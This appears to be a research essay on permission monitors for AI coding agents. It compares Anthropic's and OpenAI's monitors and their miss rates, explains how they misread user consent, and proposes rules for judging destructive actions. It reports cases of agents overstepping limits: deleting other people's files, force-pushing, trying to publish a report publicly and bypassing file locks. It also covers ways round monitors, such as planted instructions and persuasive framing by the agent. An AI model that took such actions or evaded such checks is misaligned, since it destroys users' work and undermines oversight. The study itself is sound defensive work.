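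One soft rule prohibits irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, which covers the disk deletion. The developer asked for free space without naming the directory, so the monitor should block the command in both variants. The monitor can decide this without information about who made the files or whether a copy exists. The drawback is that the rule also covers deleting an old cache that nobody wants.

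The rule gives less protection if the developer says "delete that directory" and identifies it. The fourth tier checks whether the user named the exact action, so her request lifts the block. She may still know nothing about the most important circumstance, the colleague's results.

### Circumstances that change the act

Many of the newer rules depend on facts outside the command. The table gives examples from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Several involve Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. A commit is one recorded version, a repository is a project with its history, and a push uploads commits to another copy of the repository.

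| Command | Deciding fact | What the command may amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Reset a repository to its last commit | Whether it contains uncommitted work | Tidying up, or destroying work that exists nowhere else |
| Push confidential code | Whether the destination is public | Sharing with colleagues, or leaking |
| Rewrite the latest commit | Whether the agent made it in this session, and whether anyone has pushed it | Correcting its own work, or altering a record that others rely on |
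| Delete a computing job | Whether the agent created it in this session | Cleaning up after itself, or stopping someone else's job |
| Delete files from a shared scratch area | Whether the command names a path or selects files by pattern or age | Removing a chosen item, or sweeping up files that nobody has checked |

For the first row, Claude Code runs a status check before a command that could discard uncommitted work and passes the result to the monitor, which gives the monitor information that the command text cannot contain. There is no equivalent check for a scratch directory outside any repository, so the monitor would not receive the information that the colleague's results had no other copy.

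The second row is harder to get right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a new check on whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted destination. But the monitor treats a repository as private unless its address and name suggest otherwise or the monitor can read evidence that it is public. If the agent looks up the repository and finds that it is public, the monitor does not automatically receive that result. It would have to get the information another way, such as from a message by the user.

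Another rule covers commands whose target the monitor cannot identify. A forced deletion may refer to a directory through a variable, a name that stands for a value set elsewhere. If the value came only from earlier output, the monitor blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path. This is a sensible response to an incomplete description, because the same text could delete a temporary folder or someone's home directory. In OpenAI's accidental deletions of home directories, the model had tried to redefine the variable that points to the home directory. According to the statement Willison quotes, this happened most commonly with both the sandbox and Auto-review off, so these cases are weak evidence about how well Codex's monitor works.

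Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested whether such facts help by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by telling it the repository's visibility and the state of uncommitted work, and by giving it explicit rules on handling data. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic added the facts and rules together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

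These facts are unusually easy to get in programming, where software already records who changed what and when. A monitor for an agent that handles email or payments would need other sources, and neither company's figures show how well its approach would work there.

### Review at the sandbox boundary

Codex first sorts actions by where they take effect. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions within those limits run without review. When the agent needs to go beyond them, it asks for approval, and a second Codex agent, the monitor, reviews the request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which denied seven.

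The sandbox's limits therefore determine whether anyone considers a richer description at all. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, advises users with too many reviews to let Codex write to additional narrow areas, such as scratch directories they intentionally use. That is reasonable for a private scratch directory, but on the shared machine in the disk case it could let the agent delete the colleague's results without review, because the description "changed a file in a permitted place" would be enough to allow the deletion.

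For actions that do reach the monitor, OpenAI (2026) describes a rule that lets the monitor approve a low-risk action automatically but requires sufficient authorization from the user for a high-risk one. The decision therefore depends heavily on the estimated risk, which depends on how the action is described. "Removes a large directory from a scratch area" sounds much less risky than "erases files that may have no backup".

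OpenAI instructs an agent whose action has been denied not to pursue "the same outcome" through a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask. Naming the outcome is better than naming the command, since an agent could delete the same files with many different commands. But an outcome can also be described broadly or narrowly, like the harms in the court cases about foreseeability. If the outcome of the disk deletion is "free space", the instruction seems to forbid even moving the directory to another disk. If it is "the loss of these files", the agent may move them but may not delete them with a different tool. The phrase "materially safer" supports the second reading, because it concerns the harm that led to the denial.

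Anthropic gives its agent a similar instruction, and one of its internal incidents shows why. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Both actions could be called "sharing the report", but only the second would have leaked it. The monitor blocked the publication and prompted the user to decide what to do.

Both products also limit repeated attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews.

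### What each monitor receives

The two companies made different choices about how much of the trajectory to show the monitor.

| Information | Claude Code's monitor | Codex's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No, apart from specific additions such as the status check | Relevant ones |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
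| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Its own read-only checks | No | Yes, but it rarely makes them |

Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that it owns a file. It removes tool results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

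Anthropic compared this selection with two others. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the monitor did worse on its test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. When it supplied only the tool calls, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either comparison. It also reports only the combined effect of adding the messages and results, so readers cannot tell whether the agent's framing or the extra length made the monitor worse.

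Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to leaving out tool results. If the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a query result or made it up. Yang and colleagues' results on job cancellations suggest that this missing information can matter a great deal.

In the disk case, if the agent used its file-reading tool to open the note about the missing copy, Claude Code's monitor would receive neither the note nor a record that the agent had opened it. The monitor could not distinguish the informed variant from the uninformed one, so it would have to rely on a rule that covers both. Codex's monitor could receive the note, so it could recognize that the deletion would destroy the only copy. But it might also receive a visible update in which the agent called the directory "leftover files". Supplying tool results without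 the agent's commentary would avoid that risk, though hostile instructions in the results would remain a problem.

When one agent delegates a task to a helper, the first agent's instruction appears in the helper's transcript where the user's message would normally be, so "Delete this directory" looks like a request from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the monitor can still identify it as the agent's own choice, and reviews the helper's actions at the end.

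### Seeing the danger but misreading the consent

Claude Code's monitor judges actions in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. If the first stage flags an action, the second takes the same input and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March, when the monitor ran on the model Sonnet 4.6.

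| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the wrongful blocks, but it allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to recognize.

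In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a project's code) and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history in the shared copy, the monitor took the request as consent. In other cases, the monitor treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the monitor's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

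The description problem applies to the user's words as well as to the agent's action. As O'Neill observed, people consent to an action under some descriptions and not others. The user consented to cleaning up the pull request, and a force-push may be a way of doing that. The monitor recognized the action as cleanup but overlooked that she had not consented to a force-push.

Anthropic's newer rules specify which description the consent must cover. A force-push requires a request such as "force-push this branch", and "clean up the repo" is not enough. Under some stricter rules, if a change to the code would send secrets elsewhere when it runs, the user must have named that effect, not just asked to commit or push the change. Before material from a sensitive file can go into a message or a commit, the user must have named both the source and the destination. In the disk case, a rule of this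 kind would require the developer to approve "deleting files that may be the only copy", and approval to delete the directory would no longer be enough.

When a user overrides a denial in Codex, the approval is just as narrow. It covers one retry of that exact action, and the monitor can still refuse that retry.

The same command can get opposite verdicts depending on who asked for it. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defenses for agents, used the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to tell Claude Code to propose particular calls. Auto mode allowed some and denied others. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. That is largely how the fourth tier should work, but it means the monitor's accuracy depends on the software correctly recording which words came from the user.

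OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, but they do not give the number of cases. The 9.7% it missed cannot fairly be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI compared these decisions with requests that users had approved, so some of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused may have been dangerous actions that users approved without much scrutiny.

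The researchers also report 99.3% recall on three kinds of attack that plant instructions in what the agent reads. Recall falls to 90.2% when other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, are included. According to a footnote, the monitor allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. A reader who described those cases as more serious would calculate a different miss rate from the same decisions.

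### Compared with human reviewers

Anthropic's August article compares auto mode with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, the testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and both missed 110. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not fall.

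This is good evidence that people stop reading permission prompts. It is much weaker evidence about choosing between descriptions, because the researchers picked commands that were clearly dangerous. The swapped command also had no natural connection to what the tester had asked for, so the study involved little of the misread consent that caused most of the misses Anthropic examined. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose and known more about the files.

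In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how severe each harm was and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Separate ratings are a good design because they prevent a severe harm from counting as unauthorized just for being severe. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own modes, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

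### Outside tests on ambiguous requests

Independent researchers found a much higher miss rate when they made the limits of a request unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 development and operations tasks with a clear goal but an ambiguous target or level of risk. Some of the 253 actions that changed something were out of scope, and 81% of those went ahead. The researchers attribute the gap between this rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do not see the two as contradictory.

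Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the monitor because Claude Code allows file edits inside the project without review. When the expected command for removing old files was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state, which had an equivalent effect. Instructing the monitor to judge real-world impact cannot help with actions it never receives. Even among the 160 actions it did judge, the monitor allowed 70.3% of those out of scope and blocked 31.9% of those in scope.

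In November, Yang and colleagues tested newer versions of both products on the same tasks. The table shows each monitor's results during the tasks, then on repeated decisions with and without a sentence stating the permitted scope.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved during the tasks | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) |
| Authorized actions blocked during the tasks | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
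| Miss rate on repeated decisions, without and with the scope | 67% → 8% | 92% → 20–26% |
| False-positive rate on repeated decisions, without and with the scope | 42% → 2% | 10% → 3% |

Each monitor judged a different agent's actions, so the table does not rank the products. The counts for Claude Code are also unstable, since its monitor missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. Still, neither monitor blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones when the request did not state the scope.

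With the original requests, Codex's monitor rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorized. With the added sentence stating the scope, it rated only six that way. The first result resembles Anthropic's consent finding but has a different cause. Anthropic's monitor treated consent the user had given for something else as covering the action, whereas in this test the user had mostly not stated the limits.

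Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex's monitor missed 77 of the 84 actions with its default model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 when the researchers switched to Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The lower miss rate therefore did not show better judgement, and wrongful blocks in another set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

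Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the monitors. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the added sentence on three coding agents, and the agents took no out-of-scope actions in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. In the disk case, if the developer wrote "delete only files that I created", the monitor might never have to decide how to describe deleting a colleague's directory.

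## A specification for the description a monitor should judge

Users seldom write instructions like "delete only files that I created". When Qu and colleagues removed statements of permission from otherwise identical prompts, Claude Code's rate of overeager actions rose from 0% to 17.1%. A monitor's policy therefore has to specify which descriptions of an action count when the user hasn't. The eight rules below would do this. Some come from law or existing monitors, and those marked as proposals still need testing.

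| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. Record effects, targets and circumstances before naming the act | Existing monitors |
| 2. Test every prohibited description, up to a stated causal limit | Proposal |
| 3. Treat near-certain and constitutive harms as part of the act | Criminal law and philosophy; using the monitor's evidence instead of the agent's beliefs is a proposal |
| 4. Fix the breadth of each harm type in advance, by the reason for the prohibition | Accident law; researchers have tested written boundaries on monitors |
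| 5. Join steps that serve one result | Tax law; some existing monitors do part of this |
| 6. Read consent as covering only what the user would recognize as requested | Existing monitors and tests; requiring consent from whoever bears the loss is a proposal |
| 7. Let the agent's own account raise suspicion but never remove it | Proposal; some existing monitors ignore the account |
| 8. Send unresolved cases to a person | Existing monitors; the choice of person is a proposal |

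The rules produce one of three verdicts. Let *T* be the prohibited types that the recorded facts show to be true of an event *e*, and let *U* be the types that the facts leave open. Let *C* be the types that valid consent or a written exception covers. The monitor then applies these lines in order:

block *e* if *T* \ *C* ≠ ∅
otherwise, ask a person if *U* \ *C* ≠ ∅
otherwise, allow *e*

### Recording the facts first

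Under rule 1, the monitor writes down what a command will change, what it will affect and the circumstances that matter, such as who made the files and whether a copy exists. It does this before considering whether the command amounts to destroying someone's work. This stops it from describing the action only as "ran a delete command". It also makes disapproval less likely to shape the description, as seems to have happened in the chairman experiment.

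The fields in AIRGuard's typed records are one model for this. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They use the action, the object and the environment, three attributes that a US government standard requires for access decisions. They gave coding agents 69 kinds of operations task and varied how clearly the instructions specified each attribute. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed. Wording that placed the task on a shared or production system barely reduced the agents' willingness to act, so a monitor shouldn't assume that the agent has checked whose system it is on.

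The record also needs an "unknown" value, because a monitor that must answer yes or no will guess about backups. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, used such a label for test cases that could not be decided from the tool call alone.

This rule takes more time and computing because the monitor has to look things up and read more. Shortening its input to save money is risky. When Beno cut very long tool calls to their first 16 kilobytes, hazard detection rates fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models, though the test included only 20 such calls.

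### Choosing which descriptions to test

Rule 2 requires the monitor to check the recorded facts against every prohibited type of action, because a helpful description can hide a harmful one. A monitor that looks for the single best description may choose "freed disk space", which is accurate and sounds harmless. The rule follows O'Neill's point that several principles apply to an act at once.

Without a limit, the accordion effect would bring back the rule that blocks nearly everything. The proposed limit has three parts. The monitor considers an effect only if

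- something in the record gives a specific reason to expect it,
- the effect does not lie beyond the first loss that the policy names, and
- no later choice by someone who knows the relevant facts comes in between.

The colleague's loss of results falls within this limit, but a missed deadline does not. An outage two months after a bug fix counts only if the record shows that another program relied on the bug. For leaks, the policy should define the disclosure itself as the loss, so the monitor does not have to predict what a stranger would do with a secret. The third part, which adapts Hart and Honoré's principle, needs an exception that courts have recognized, for cases where the agent's job includes guarding against the later choice.

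Checking many types multiplies false alarms. If each of *k* rules wrongly fires at rate *f*, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless actions that the monitor interrupts is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Beno tested 23 rules, each defined in one sentence. One of the better models applied a rule in only 2.49% of the individual decisions where that rule should not have fired. If its errors were independent, the model would interrupt about 44% of harmless actions. The actual figure was 30.6%, because errors tended to fall on the same actions, but that many interruptions would still make an agent very annoying to use. Beno recommends counting interruptions per action instead of errors per rule.

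Rule 3 prevents the agent from excusing a loss as a side effect. A harm counts as part of the act if the recorded facts make it virtually certain, which is the threshold English criminal law uses, or if the agent's means itself constitutes the harm, as FitzPatrick proposed. Criminal courts ask what the defendant knew, but a monitor should use everything in its own record.

The rule has the same drawbacks as in criminal law. Even a routine deletion needs consent or a written exception to justify it, and the rule does not cover a loss that is likely but not nearly certain. If the loss would be irreversible, the monitor should treat a substantial probability of it as "unknown", which leads to a look-up and, if necessary, a question.

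### Fixing the breadth of a harm

In the court cases about burns and explosions, each side could choose a broad or narrow description after the accident. Rule 4 removes that choice by requiring the policy's author to define each harm type beforehand, state its purpose, and give examples of what does and does not count. Courts develop similar conventions, but over many cases.

Beno's main experiment tested how much written boundaries help. It used 2,643 synthetic tool calls and 23 models, mostly "decision models", which return a probability for each question without generating text. Each model judged the calls first using one-sentence rules, then using the same rules with examples and counterexamples. With the longer rules, all 23 models detected a larger share of hazards, by 5.5 to 26.1 points, and 21 had a lower false-positive rate. For the model that had interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions,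 detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2% and interruptions fell to 4.8%.

The strongest models detected hazards about as well when general descriptions replaced the command names in the examples, so they were apparently using the boundaries and not just matching words. However, Beno works for a company that sells such a monitor. The answer key also followed the fuller boundaries, so some of the "misses" under the short definitions may have been reasonable narrower readings.

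A clear boundary can still be in the wrong place. Beno's rule on permanent deletion covers removing any file, including build files that software can generate again. It excludes dry runs and moving files to a recoverable trash folder. That would suit a policy meant to make someone confirm every permanent deletion, but the purpose in the disk case is narrower. A suitable entry might read:

> **Loss of needed files.** This category is meant to stop people losing work they still need. It covers deleting or overwriting files that somebody may need and that nobody can restore or regenerate within an hour, and exposing such files to automatic deletion. It does not cover dry runs, moves to a recoverable location, or temporary files that the agent made during the task.

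The one-hour limit determines whether an expensive repeat of an experiment counts as recovery. A different team might reasonably choose a day instead. The drawback of rule 4 is that someone has to make such choices and revise them when unforeseen cases arise.

### Joining steps

Rule 5 deals with harm that no single step seems to cause. The monitor keeps one record of the whole trajectory, including the work of helper agents. It judges two steps together if the first achieved nothing for the task by itself, or if the second completes a loss that the first made possible. The first condition is the mutual-interdependence test from tax law. The second condition covers the agent that moves the colleague's directory to a folder that another agent routinely empties.

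AIRGuard already does part of this. Qin and colleagues describe a ledger that stores each action with its authority, estimated risk, verdict and observed effect. The system becomes stricter when it detects a pattern such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network. But there is no general solution yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and lists limiting the combined effect of an agent's actions as one of two main unresolved problems.

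A monitor that combines steps into one description will sometimes combine unrelated ones, especially in a long task. Requiring the steps to affect the same files, account or data would reduce that error, but the monitor would still have to read a longer record before each verdict.

### Consent and the agent's account

Rule 6 addresses the finding that Anthropic's monitor usually recognized the danger in the misses examined but misread the user's consent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) offers a workable test. Its grading instructions define the "effective mandate" as what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized. A phrase like "do whatever it takes" widens the mandate but never covers a destructive act it does not name. A user who approves an edit before anyone knows that the file is locked has not approved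 unlocking it.

Consent should also come from someone entitled to give it. Lim and Neo's instructions let a user approve using a colleague's login credential, as long as the user knows whose it is. The proposed rule is stricter when someone other than the user would bear the loss, because in that case only that person's consent counts, as in McMahan's account.

Under this rule, the agent will have to ask more questions, including some whose answers seem obvious to the user. Yang and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the permitted scope is uncertain, but they did not measure how often this would be needed.

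Several designs keep the agent's explanation away from the monitor. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers through the screen, the monitor judges the proposed action from the user's original instruction and the current state of the screen. This prevents the agent from persuading the monitor, but it also hides admissions such as "I don't care whose files these are", which would give the monitor a good reason to look more closely.

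Rule 7 lets the monitor use the agent's admissions without reading text that might persuade it. A separate model could read the agent's account and pass on only a warning flag, never the text or a reason for leniency. This separation matters because Anthropic's monitor did worse when it received the agent's messages together with tool results. AIRGuard likewise uses its own risk estimates only as grounds for caution, not leniency.

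This rule has two drawbacks. A true explanation, such as "I created this file a minute ago", does not help the agent until the monitor confirms it from the log. An agent that voices doubts also gets more scrutiny than one that stays silent. Agents trained to avoid blocks might learn to write less about their doubts, so developers would be wise to keep the warning flags out of training.

### Asking a person

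Some cases will remain unresolved after the monitor has looked up what it can. Rule 8 sends these to a person so that the monitor does not have to guess. Questions to a person can be rare. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, presented by Trębacz and colleagues, the agent receives seven denials. It finds a safer alternative after four of them and stops to ask the user after the other three.

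The question should go to whoever would bear the loss, if the monitor can identify and reach them. The question should include the recorded facts, not the agent's summary of them, for example, "May I delete this directory, which you made and which has no backup?"

Asking a person for approval causes delay, and the person may not pay attention. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak links of a secure system because they may approve a prompt without understanding it. Sometimes nobody is available to ask. For this reason, when Claude Code runs without a user interface, it ends the process after too many denials. For deletions, the safe default is to leave the files where they are.

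### The disk deletion and a harmless look-alike

In a third case, alongside the informed and uninformed variants, the developer makes the same request, and the agent proposes to delete another 40-gigabyte directory in the same scratch area. This directory contains software packages that the developer's build tool downloaded and can download again in ten minutes.

| | Informed variant | Uninformed variant | Harmless deletion |
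|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the disk | Removes 40 gigabytes | Removes 40 gigabytes | Removes 40 gigabytes |
| Who made the files | The colleague | The colleague | The developer's build tool |
| Whether anyone can restore them | No, according to the note | No, according to the backup log | Yes, from the package server |
| "Loss of needed files" | True | True | False |
| Consent to that loss | None | None | Not needed |
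| Agent's account: "freeing space for the build" | Does not help | Does not help | Not needed |
| Verdict | Block | Block | Allow |

The monitor blocks both variants of the original deletion, but in the uninformed variant it has to look up the missing fact itself. If it could not reach the backup log, the type would remain unknown and the monitor would ask the colleague. The developer's request for more space would not be enough to allow the deletion, because she would not recognize "destroy my colleague's results" as what she had asked for.

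After the block, the operator should respond differently to the two variants. An agent that read the note and still tried to delete the directory has shown that it will knowingly destroy someone's work, so the operator should review its other actions. An agent that had not read the note needs an instruction to look inside directories before deleting them. Either agent could then move the files to another disk, as long as they stay intact and the colleague can find them.

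The harmless deletion passes because rule 4 defines the harm by its purpose. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful results from coding agents, makes a similar distinction. Under its criteria, a user may have requested the deletion of generated temporary files, but deleting unrelated files in the same temporary area is excess. Another criterion is whether a careful, competent agent could have completed the task without the harmful result. In the original disk case, such an agent could have moved the directory or asked first.

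All three commands look alike, so the monitor can use the specification to distinguish them only if it has ownership and recovery information. Without it, the monitor would also have to ask the developer a pointless question about the package directory.

### What a wider description costs

Dangerous actions are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. Let π be the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the false-negative rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

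π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*]

The figures below assume that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first column uses the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic published in March. The second shows the results if a wider rule halved the misses but raised the false-positive rate to 2%.

| | Published rates | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 10 | 8.3 | 9.15 |
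| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct blocks | About 8 of 48 (17%) | About 9 of 209 (4%) |

The wider rule stops 0.85 more dangerous actions and 160 more harmless ones, which is about 188 wrongful blocks for each additional catch. In Claude Code, a wrongful block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. If a retry takes one minute, each additional catch takes about three hours of the agent's time. That is worthwhile if the catch saves months of research, but not if it saves a file that someone could restore in five minutes.

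Sending every block to a person takes much more time. At five minutes each, 188 interruptions take nearly 16 hours. People would also stop reading the prompts carefully, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, so they would let through some of the additional actions the monitor catches.

Looking up facts before blocking could prevent many of the additional wrongful blocks. If look-ups cleared nine in ten of them, 16 would remain, and about 9 of 65 blocks would be correct. The share of correct blocks also depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If 100 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, about 32% of the wider rule's blocks would be correct instead of 4%. A team could therefore justify wider descriptions for an agent on a production server than for one on a private test machine.

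### Objections to explicit rules

One objection to fixed rules is that anyone who knows where a boundary lies can stay just inside it. Recording an action's effects makes this harder, because rewording a command does not change what it does. The remaining weak points are thresholds and exceptions. Surapani and colleagues describe an email that passes every format check but contains customer data from an unrelated task. Each exception should therefore state its purpose, as the tax case about Gregory's empty company suggests.

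If the rules were left unwritten, an agent could still game the verdict through its choice of words, and an auditor would have no rule to compare the verdict with. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that when a policy is explicit, people can explain its decisions and check it against a specification. If enforcement works correctly, they can also narrow what the policy permits without accidentally allowing something it used to forbid.

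However, stating a rule is not enough by itself. Lim and Neo put three models in situations where they needed to edit a locked file. After the project's instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing such locks, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

A more practical worry is that wide descriptions will stop agents from doing useful work, and sometimes they do. In one test, AIRGuard reduced the share of harmless tasks that GPT-5.4-mini completed from 86% to 75%. But more explicit rules can reduce wrongful blocks, as they did in Beno's experiment. In Yang and colleagues' tests, stating the permitted scope reduced the pooled false-positive rate from 25% to 9%. The best compromise is to use wide descriptions only for irreversible losses.

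Even a capable language model needs written rules, because it cannot infer a limit that only the user knows. When requests in Yang and colleagues' tests did not state the permitted scope, even the model setting that best separated authorized from out-of-scope actions blocked 30% of the authorized actions and missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risks and users' intentions, which gives some support to relying on such models without written rules. A policy can still leave ordinary matters to the model, such as whether a dry run deletes anything, and reserve its rules for choices that people should make.

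The last objection, that only outcomes should count, does not work for a monitor, which has to decide before there is an outcome. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains monitors to intervene in time, gives no credit for prevention if the monitor steps in after the last action it could have stopped. The outcome is still what matters to the colleague, who wants her results to survive, and it is easier to check whether a file still exists than to agree on what an agent did.

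Judging by outcomes also rewards luck. An agent that deletes a directory without looking does no lasting harm if a backup exists, but it may delete another tomorrow that has no backup. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved policy violations. A score based only on success would have hidden them. Outcomes are more useful for checking the monitor's records. If the monitor allowed a deletion because it had recorded that the files were recoverable, someone can test that record by trying to recover them.
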